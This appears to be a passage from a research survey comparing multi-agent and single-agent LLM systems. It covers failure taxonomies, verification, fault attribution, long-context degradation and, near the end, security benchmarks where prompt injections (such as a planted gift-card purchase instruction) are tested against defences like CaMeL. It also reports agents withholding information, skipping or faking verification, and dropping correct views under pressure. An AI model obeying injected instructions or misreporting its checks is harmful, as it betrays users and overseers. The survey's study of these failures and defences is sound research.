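The direction of communication also matters. In one task from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one agent has an error code and another has the manual that explains it. If the first agent can send the code, the second needs to return only one entry. If messages can go only from the second agent to the first, the second must prepare for every possible code. The travel assistant's mail component has the same problem. If the search component could ask whether the traveller is free on Friday evening, a one-word answer would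 prevent the mistake. But allowing that question would also open a channel from the search component to the part of the system that reads the private email.

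## Failure analyses of multi-agent runs

Success rates measure how much performance a team loses but not what went wrong, so some researchers read traces, the step-by-step logs of what each agent wrote and did, and classify the mistakes. These studies describe in detail how teams fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how many failures come from splitting the task, because most of them don't examine single agents for comparison.

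### Fourteen failure modes

The most widely used classification of failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. One framework, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents as executives, programmers and testers. The models were mostly of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation.

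The researchers first studied 150 traces without fixing any categories in advance, and grouped the problems they found into 14 failure modes. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their final agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree half of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they actually agreed 94% of the time.

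That score applies only to the human annotators. OpenAI's o1 language model labelled most of the traces, and its agreement with the humans was lower, at 0.77. Small differences between the shares below therefore mean little. The last column, which is not from the paper, marks whether each mode, as defined, can occur in a single agent.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels | Possible in a single agent? |
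|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Yes |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% | No |
| | Repeats completed steps | 15.7% | Yes |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Yes |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Yes |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes |
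| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Yes |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% | No |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Yes |
| Verification and stopping (23.5%) | Stops too early | 6.2% | Yes |
| | Skips verification or does only part of it | 8.2% | Yes |
| | Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% | Yes |

In one example from the system design group of failures, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4", but ChatDev wrote one that accepts pairs of coordinates.

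In an example of misalignment, a supervisor agent instructed a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent had information about the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't request it. They repeated the failed login until the task failed. The example fits two failure modes, withholding information and not requesting it.

In one example of poor verification, ChatDev's reviewers confirmed that a chess program compiled but never checked it against the rules of the game, so it still had bugs when someone tried to play.

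The shares are percentages of all labels, so they add up to 100% even though one run can have several labels. Cemri and colleagues also found some of these failure modes in successful runs, so a label records that a mistake occurred but doesn't establish that it caused a failure.

### Failures that a single agent shares

Only three of the failure modes require a second agent or an assigned role, and together they account for about 4% of the labels. Even in the group named after misalignment between agents, nearly two thirds of the labels are for an agent drifting off the task or acting against its own reasoning, which can also happen in a single-agent system.

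Studies of single agents have found many of the same problems. Bouzenia and colleagues examined 120 runs and found incoherent reasoning, ignored tool feedback, and loops of repeated actions, according to the review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines 27 earlier papers on agent failures. One of these found that web agents with long histories failed mostly because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

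*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which provides the most recent evidence, tested 22 combinations of a model and a program that runs it, such as Codex or Claude Code. The 15 models included GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, all much newer than the models behind the 14 modes. It derived 536 narrower descriptions from 1,244 failures. In one recurring failure, an agent kept planning a tool call until the run ended but never made it. In another, an agent kept researching and never created the file it was supposed to deliver. A single agent can make either mistake, although both closely resemble the modes "acts against its own reasoning" and "doesn't recognise when to stop".

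*ProbeAgent* also tests its explanations, which isn't possible by reading traces alone. For example, if an agent computes a total but never saves the report, *ProbeAgent* builds new tasks that also end with saving a result but use different data and formats. It attributes the failure to the agent's general behaviour only if the failure recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks. Human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to individual failures.

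A failure mode that a single agent can show may still be much more common in a team, so splitting the work may cause more than 4% of team failures. An agent may repeat a step because it received no message that another agent had finished it, and a programmer agent may ignore part of the specification because a manager agent's summary left it out. To measure this, researchers would need to run a single agent on the same tasks with the same model, label both sets of traces in the same way, and compare the number of failures of each kind per run. Without that comparison, the 14 shares can't be used to calculate how much splitting lowers performance.

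Splitting may also remove some failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, and compares its own taxonomy with the 14 modes. It argues that three of the modes (losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps) require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent has its own context. These three make up about 21% of the labels.

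But private contexts bring other problems, and the same taxonomy includes cases where an agent never discovers that another agent has the ability it needs, or where the scope of a job is distorted when one agent delegates it. The first problem has no counterpart among the 14 modes, which were derived from traces of systems with a common orchestrator and workspace. Restricted components are closer to agents with private contexts, so the standard taxonomy probably omits some of the ways a system designed for safety would fail.

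Newer multi-agent systems have also received less attention than newer single agents. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the 14 failure modes to more recent systems, but those systems run on the small models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The strongest current models may make fewer simple mistakes, such as repeating steps, and other failures would then make up a larger share of the total.

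### What the attempted fixes gained

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems, first by rewriting the agents' prompts and then by changing how the agents work together. In ChatDev, the new prompts defined the roles more clearly. The new structure let the agents return to earlier stages, and work ended only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the team had addressed every review comment, or when the agents reached a maximum number of rounds. The other system, built with the AG2 framework, solves school-level mathematics problems. Its new prompt added a verification step, and its new structure assigned solving, coding and verifying to separate agents.

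| System and test | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, is the difference between 8 and 13 working programs out of 32, which could be due to chance. The new structure also allowed more rounds of work, so some of the gain may come from extra compute. In the mathematics system, a better prompt did at least as well as a separate verifier. This would be expected if many of the failures came from unclear instructions, which would also hinder a single agent.

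Still, the repaired ChatDev failed on most of the programs. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such systems need deeper changes to their design. A model too weak for the task would explain these results equally well, and a single-agent baseline would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

### How errors compound, and what a checker is worth

Verification matters because errors accumulate over a long task, whether a single agent or a team does it. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance that all 50 go right is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%.

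Now add a checker after every step. It catches a share *c* of the errors, the worker retries each step in which the checker found one, and the retry fails with probability *r*. If a step originally fails with probability ε, the chance that an error remains is

ε(1 − *c*) + ε*cr*

The first term covers errors the checker misses, and the second covers failed retries. With ε = 1%, *c* = 80% and *r* = 1%, the result is 0.2% + 0.008% = 0.208%. The chance of completing all 50 steps rises to 0.99792⁵⁰, or about 90%.

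The same checker helps less if it looks only at the finished task. If the agent repeats all 50 steps once when the checker detects a failure, the success rate is 60.5% + 39.5% × 80% × 60.5% = 79.6%. That is about 10 points lower than with a check after each step, and the agent has to repeat the whole task in nearly a third of cases.

These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's. If half of the worker's errors instead come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, the checker catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so *c* falls to 40%. The table gives the chance of completing 50 steps under several assumptions.

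| Checking after each step | Errors caught | Retries that fail | All 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0% | – | 60.5% |
| Independent checker | 80% | 1% | 90.1% |
| Checker shares half of the worker's blind spots | 40% | 1% | 73.9% |
| Independent checker, but the worker often repeats its mistake | 80% | 50% | 74.0% |
| Checker shares all of the worker's blind spots | 0% | – | 60.5% |

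A shared blind spot removes more than half of the checker's benefit in the third row, and all of it in the last. As the fourth row shows, even a very good checker achieves little if the worker repeats its mistake after criticism, so a developer may gain more by giving the retry to a different model than by improving the checker.

Measured detection rates can be well below 80%. When the verifiers in *TeamBench* gave a verdict on failing work, they rejected only 51% of it. A checker with that detection rate would raise success on the 50 steps to 78%, if its errors were independent and the retries were good.

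Some teams of agents do not check their work at all. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced a confident probability forecast even though its later agents never verified that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another of its cases, agents criticised one another's forecasts until the only agent with the correct view gave it up. An additional reviewer made the result worse in that case, which the formula above doesn't allow for. Checks can also lapse because each agent leaves them to the others, a form of diffusion of responsibility.

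Like Anchan and Sen's model, the arithmetic overestimates failure because it treats every uncorrected error as fatal. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) created training data by planting errors in successful runs, but had to discard the runs that still succeeded because later agents had recovered. The error rate ε should therefore include only errors that no later step would repair. Kim, Gu and colleagues' amplification factors can't provide this rate because they measure extra work.

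None of this requires multiple agents, since a developer can add a checker to a single agent. Running the program or comparing a total with the original invoices is often a more independent check than asking another copy of the same model.

### Tracing a failure to its source

Defenders of modular systems expect them to be easier to debug because each component has a defined job. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm that designs a team for each question produced 126 of these systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand.

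The decisive error in a failed run is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. For example, one team of agents had to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten rankings. At step 12, a web agent retrieved a table with all the data needed. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, because the data was right and the final answer followed from the comparison.

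Finding such errors is hard for people too. The three expert annotators spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. Given the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only about 9%. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, it found the decisive step in 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. A binary search, in which it repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error, usually scored in between. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the decisive step.

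The methods did better in aggregate. On the hand-designed team, all three correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. That may be enough for a developer deciding which component to improve.

Accuracy has risen considerably since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. The best results on each benchmark follow.

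| Study | Failures | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When, 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, the same failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When Pro, 300 failures with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Better models explain only part of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole log at once, the models found the exact step in 15% to 18% of the natural failures. The step-by-step method also remains weak, scoring between 11% and 32% in *ReCast* (2026) with three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on two benchmarks.

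Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. On Who&When Pro, reading the whole log was enough to locate about 70% of the planted errors. The 52.7% for natural failures is therefore the better guide to ordinary debugging, though predictions for those failures were within three steps of the labelled error 71.7% of the time.

Some of the remaining error may be in the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible attributions, and that scores are low largely because benchmarks accept only one. The annotators' uncertainty supports this. But a better method more than tripled exact accuracy on the same labels, so a large part of the original error came from the methods rather than the labels.

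### Whether modularity makes faults easier to find

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, the benchmark that comes closest to a direct comparison. The benchmark contains 220 failures from two multi-agent systems and from SWE-Agent, a single agent whose planning and tool-use functions count as components. The best method that used only the logs gave these results.

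| System | Failures | Right component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (a team assembled for each task) | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One (a team with fixed roles) | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent (a single agent) | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

The teams have no clear advantage. However, the systems worked on different tasks, and the margin of error for SWE-Agent is about 14 points with only 44 failures. A moderate advantage for either design could therefore have gone unnoticed.

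The contents of the logs mattered far more. Who&When logs contain only what the agents wrote, while TraceElephant also records the instructions and messages each agent received, its tools and the system's structure. Removing this extra material lowered accuracy from 66% to 54% for identifying the component responsible and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Letting the diagnosing agent rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy for the exact step slightly, to 33%.

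These results qualify the case for modularity. In the film example, the fault is easy to see because the log contains the table that the second agent received, but a single agent's log would contain the same table as a web search result. A boundary between agents helps if it makes developers record and check what passes between them, but it can also hide the cause of a failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error can pass through several agents and set off further failures that obscure where it began.

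Assigning blame also depends on what each component is supposed to do. Under the TraceElephant rules, if an agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it, the verifier is responsible, because the run could still have been saved up to that point. In the travel assistant, the mail component left out Friday's dinner, the search component didn't check for it, and the coordinator approved the flight. The log can show what information each component had, but which one to fix depends on how the designer divided their duties.

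Diagnosis can improve later performance. When Deng and colleagues fed their method's explanations into a system that turns past runs into written advice for an agent, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own analysis. Detecting errors during the run would be more useful still, since a later diagnosis can't undo actions such as the booking component's purchase of a flight. *AgentForesight* trains a small model to read each new step and either let the run continue or stop it at the first decisive error. The model's estimates of where errors occurred were about three times as close as those of the best proprietary model in the comparison. In a modular system, a natural place for such a check is the handoff to a component with more permissions.

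Restricting what each component can see makes this kind of monitoring harder. The mail component is not allowed to show the inbox to the search component, but anyone investigating a bad booking needs to see what both of them read. A complete log would combine the private emails, itinerary and payment details that the design keeps separate, so the developer has to restrict access to the log as carefully as access to the tools.

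## Experiments on long tasks, where a single agent's context fills up

Long tasks should favor modular systems most, because each component can start with a nearly empty context while a single agent's context keeps everything it has read and done. Models make more errors as their contexts fill, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. But a single agent can also clear its own context, so the benefit of a fresh context may not require several agents.

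### Errors over many turns

In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* looked for the cause with a task that needs no planning. The model has a list that pairs five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, it receives a word and must add that word's number to a running total.

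Almost every model got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often, so accuracy must have fallen during the runs.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, because the models tended to keep making mistakes when their history contained them. In models with over 200 billion parameters, length alone caused almost no loss of accuracy over 100 turns, but errors in the history still did. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected even when every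 earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history helped the other models.

Even a short conversation can reduce a model's performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick to it.

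In this study, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces of the instructions at once in a new conversation, but 76.6% when the user restated every piece at the end of the old conversation. It had the complete instructions both times, so the difference of 14 percentage points probably comes from the old conversation still being in its context. Handing the task to a fresh agent with a complete restatement would presumably have worked better than continuing with the agent that had taken part. Anchan and Sen's model excludes this kind of handoff, where a summary helps by removing misleading material.

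Newer models still have the problem. All five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did worse when instructions arrived in pieces, and the size of the drop varied by task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which let models look up documents, the top-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used it to raise the accuracy of the small Llama-3.1-8B on such conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%.

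### Long contexts in 2026 models

The best models can now find facts in very long texts. A common test hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to one of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at about a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

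Combining many facts remains much harder. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra's is 41.7%. The test has no version with short records, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from length.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) varied task length by keeping the same 15 office tasks and enlarging the environment in which the agent works. In one task, the agent compiles a final exam schedule from a course website and emails, and the longer versions contain more courses and messages. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed, by the number of tokens needed to describe the environment.

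| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some agents stopped too early. One stopped after finding no match in the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200. Others corrupted facts they had already found. For example, one agent later recorded a machine reading of 1.61 as 2.46.

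Context degradation explains only part of this decline. A schedule with more exams also takes more work and creates more chances for error. The largest environments also exceeded Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token limit, so the program had to cut the oldest text. All three models are about a year old, and their successors probably decline more slowly, given the progress on finding facts.

### Irrelevant text and dependent work

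Anchan and Sen measured gpt-oss-20b's error rate on two tasks. It stayed roughly flat when irrelevant text preceded an arithmetic problem, but rose steeply on a ledger task in which each step added a transaction to one continuous conversation.

| Tokens in context | Steps wrong | Steps wrong, without percentage fees |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 11.2% | 6.6% |
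| 13,000–16,000 | 18.5% | 12.9% |
| 20,000–25,000 | 29.4% | 22.7% |
| 30,000–36,000 | 59.8% | 54.8% |
| 36,000–45,000 | 70.7% | 68.2% |

In the first experiment, the problem contained every number the model needed, so the model could ignore all the text before the problem. In the ledger, a transaction may release a sum that an earlier transaction put on hold, or reverse an earlier deposit. It gives only the earlier transaction's identifier, so the model has to find the right entry among many similar ones. The model's own past mistakes also stay in the context.

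Part of the increase comes from how Anchan and Sen scored the steps. A fee is a percentage of the current balance, so once the balance is wrong, the scoring counts later fees as wrong even if the model calculates the percentage correctly. Leaving out fees changes the curve only a little (last column). The model also wrote more reasoning as its context grew, and some calls reached the 512-token limit and counted as failures. Without those calls, the last figure falls from 68.2% to 59.9%.

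Tests with irrelevant text probably understate how much an agent degrades during real work, where later steps depend on earlier ones. This dependence also makes handoffs harder, because a new agent needs some of the earlier entries in the context too, so greater degradation doesn't necessarily favour splitting the work among agents.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then compared a single agent with a split system on the same ledgers. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000, and each transaction adds about 400 tokens. In the split system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote the next agent a note with a target length of about 300 tokens. The note gave the balance, every open hold, and the identifiers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. Both designs had the same token limit per transaction, and the notes did not count toward it. The table gives results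 for 100 ledgers at each length.

| Transactions | Single agent: final balance right | Split system: final balance right | Single agent: tokens written per ledger | Split system: tokens written per ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The split system did better than the single agent at every ledger length, although the evidence is weakest at 20 transactions (*p* = 0.049), where it also wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100 transactions, both designs wrote about the same number of tokens, but the single agent read 2 million tokens per ledger, compared with 200,000 for the split system.

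Anchan and Sen calculated from the measured error curve and handoff penalty that splitting the task should start to outperform using a single agent at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. Their shortest ledger had 20 transactions, so they did not test whether a single agent does better on shorter ones.

The handoffs in this experiment were unusually easy because the note had room for everything a later agent could need. It listed the last twelve transactions and all open holds, and releases and reversals never referred back more than twelve transactions. In real bookkeeping, a refund might refer to a sale from six months earlier. Anchan and Sen estimate that about one in 28 handoffs spoiled the work, but the uncertainty range includes zero.

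The model was also small and ran at its lowest reasoning setting. A stronger model would probably degrade less, and an agent that could run code would avoid most of the arithmetic errors. Even the split system got nine out of ten of the longest ledgers wrong.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success of splitting up a task. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves. Earlier work had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, but failed almost completely as the number of disks grew.

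Meyerson and colleagues used the small model GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate agent. The agent received the strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move, but no earlier history. It returned the next move and the resulting position.

For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that an answer is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. A vote that requires a lead of *k* then picks the right answer with probability

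1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

A single agent that answers correctly 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of getting a million moves right without voting. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, about one decision in a billion is wrong, and the whole solution succeeds 99.9% of the time. At 99% accuracy per answer, a three-vote lead gives only a 34% chance of success, but a four-vote lead gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

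Voting is also the reason each agent made only one move. Two answers count as votes for the same option only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves are much less likely to match than single moves. The expected cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which several samples were wrong at once, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

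### Why the handoff has to be exact

Voting reduces errors in individual moves but can't restore information that a handoff leaves out. Meyerson and colleagues therefore passed on the complete state of the puzzle. The position of 20 disks on three pegs takes only about 32 bits to record, and given the strategy, the right next move depends only on that position and the previous move.

Few ordinary tasks have a state like this. In the travel example, an agent could be certain its handoff was complete only if it included the whole inbox. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, and two good summaries of an inbox will rarely match word for word.

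Software projects fall in between, because the files record the code exactly but not what the previous agent tried or learned. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents took over interrupted jobs with either the files alone or the files plus notes or a log from the previous agent. In one set of repeated runs, the additional information cut the median number of actions by 43% to 59%. The share of jobs solved improved by a smaller amount, and not as consistently. An agent that can inspect the files can apparently rediscover much of what it was not told, so a poor handoff mostly wastes time and money.

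The Hanoi agents also didn't have to plan, since the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues leave planning mostly to future work. They describe promising early results from a version that also decides how to divide a task, but only on multiplying large numbers.

Even an exact state isn't always enough. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves and the position is easy to write down, but one-move agents using OpenAI's o4-mini, with voting, solved it just 16% of the time.

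The errors were concentrated on a few moves that the model got wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right answer only 23% of the time. Because each agent sees only the current position, later agents can't notice that an earlier move was wrong.

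Success rose to 56% when the model predicted eight moves ahead at points of disagreement and the system combined predictions from neighbouring positions. On the harder puzzles, GPT-5.2 agents that made as many moves as they could before a restart beat agents that made only one. Both results suggest that giving each agent too little context can hurt performance, as Anchan and Sen's optimal chunk size would also imply. Different models failed on different moves, so a vote among several models might work better than a vote among copies of one.

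### A single agent that clears its own context

These results may support managing context rather than using several agents. In the ledger experiment, a single agent could have written itself the same note after every five transactions and then cleared its context. It would have made the same calls to the same model, so its results should have been the same. Anchan and Sen similarly call the second agent incidental in tasks with many independent branches.

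Agents already do this in two main ways. In *compaction*, a summary replaces part of the history, usually when the context is nearly full. In *context folding*, the agent opens a temporary branch for a subtask, then brings only the result back to the main thread. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) trained an agent to fold its context on coding and research tasks, and it matched or beat agents with larger context windows. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), the main thread stayed near 8,000 tokens while the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. This required training with penalties for an overlong main thread and for branches that strayed from their subtask.

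How an agent clears its context can greatly affect its accuracy. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic compaction with letting the model decide when to compact and what to summarise. On 90 questions about US government finances, with context limited to 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% with automatic compaction and 56% when it decided for itself. Kimi K3 improved only from 41% to 43%, but read 41% fewer tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 used the option in just 4% of tasks and did worse than with automatic compaction when space was tight.

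The differences shrank as the researchers allowed more context. They had set the small limits to imitate the pressure of much longer tasks. Compacting too early can also lower scores. Without an instruction to wait until the context was 85% full, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction at limits of 128,000 tokens and above.

An agent can also keep intermediate results from entering its context by writing code that calls several tools and returns only the final result. Zeng and colleagues tested this method in environments of 128,000 tokens, where it raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3%. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of the method and to 49.3% with Anthropic's.

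Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.7% when Zeng and colleagues instead ran it in Anthropic's agent framework, which lets it start subagents. In some runs it started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself in an even fuller context. The drop from 34.0% is only five or six tasks out of 75, so it could be chance. Still, a single agent with better tools did much better here than one that could delegate.

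### Restricted components on long tasks

A single agent can also get the benefit of fresh contexts, through folding or compaction, so that benefit does little to offset the safety tax. A competitor could use either method and leave all the permissions with one agent. A fair test would compare restricted components with a single agent that manages its context well, and none of these experiments made that comparison.

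A single agent also has an advantage when its summary leaves something out, because it can go back to the original. In the experiment by Devoto and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol reopened archived material after 19% of its compactions. A restricted component often can't do this, since the missing detail may be what the restriction is meant to hide. Because the single agent keeps its access to the original, compaction is no substitute for restrictions.

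Restrictions can do relatively less harm on long tasks. If the agent has to summarise its work periodically anyway, a permission boundary at one of those points adds only the loss from limiting what the summary may contain. In the theoretical ledger of 100 transactions, with five per agent, the success rate is 16.2%. If a security rule raises the loss at one handoff from 0.02 to 0.1, the success rate falls only to 14.9%. If the rule applies to all 19 handoffs, the success rate falls to 3.5%. Developers should therefore try to place boundaries where work rarely has to cross them.

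Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps would also make AI safer. Each agent would have a narrow view and little influence, so agents would be easier to audit and would find it harder to collude, and small models could do most of the work. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the Hanoi agents had no tools that could do harm and each saw the complete state of the puzzle.

In many real tasks, safety would require hiding part of that state. A handoff can be both complete and restricted only when the next component needs a small set of facts that the designer can specify in advance, as in the expert-designed investor system. The travel assistant's mail component could safely pass on the latest acceptable arrival time, but only if its designer had included a field for it.

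## Security benchmarks: the cost of restricting what each component can see and do

Security researchers divide an agent into components so that untrusted text can't control its actions, then measure how many ordinary tasks it can still do. These benchmarks are the most direct evidence of how much restricting components for safety reduces performance. Reported losses range from a few percentage points to every task in the benchmark, depending mainly on how often the agent has to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do.

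### AgentDojo and its utility score

Most of the studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. A typical task takes three or four steps, and the agent has about 20 tools to choose from. A program checks whether the agent reached the user's goal, and *utility* is the share of tasks that pass.

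Researchers then plant prompt injections in the data that the agent reads and run the tasks again. In recent versions, pairing user tasks with injections gives 949 cases. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the injected instructions. Utility without attacks shows how much the defence reduces performance in ordinary use. Utility under attack can be higher with a defence than without one, because an undefended agent may abandon the user's task.

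### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL is the best-known design that restricts components. It builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Suppose the traveller from the earlier example asks her assistant to send her sister the address of the conference hotel.

First, a planner sees the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails, and writes a short program. The program finds the conference invitation, extracts the hotel's address, looks up the sister in the contacts and sends her a message.

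An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It stores the invitation in a variable and never sends the contents back to the planner. To extract the address, it calls a second, quarantined model that reads the invitation but has no tools.

The interpreter also keeps a record with each value, showing where the data originated and who may receive it (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). The hotel address carries the record of the email it came from. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the email tool's rules, which might require that the recipient come from the request or the contacts and be allowed to see the content. If a call breaks a rule, the system can block it or ask the user.

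If the invitation contains an instruction to buy a gift card, it has no effect, because the program has no line for buying anything. But a false hotel address would still reach the sister. The design fixes which actions the agent takes, and only the rules limit what untrusted data goes into those actions.

The planner also has to know in advance what to look for, so a program for booking a flight could still miss Friday's dinner.

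Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 and reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL therefore solved 8% fewer tasks and failed 44% more. The loss of 7 percentage points is among the smallest reported for a design that enforces its rules outside the model.

### FIDES and the two parts of the loss

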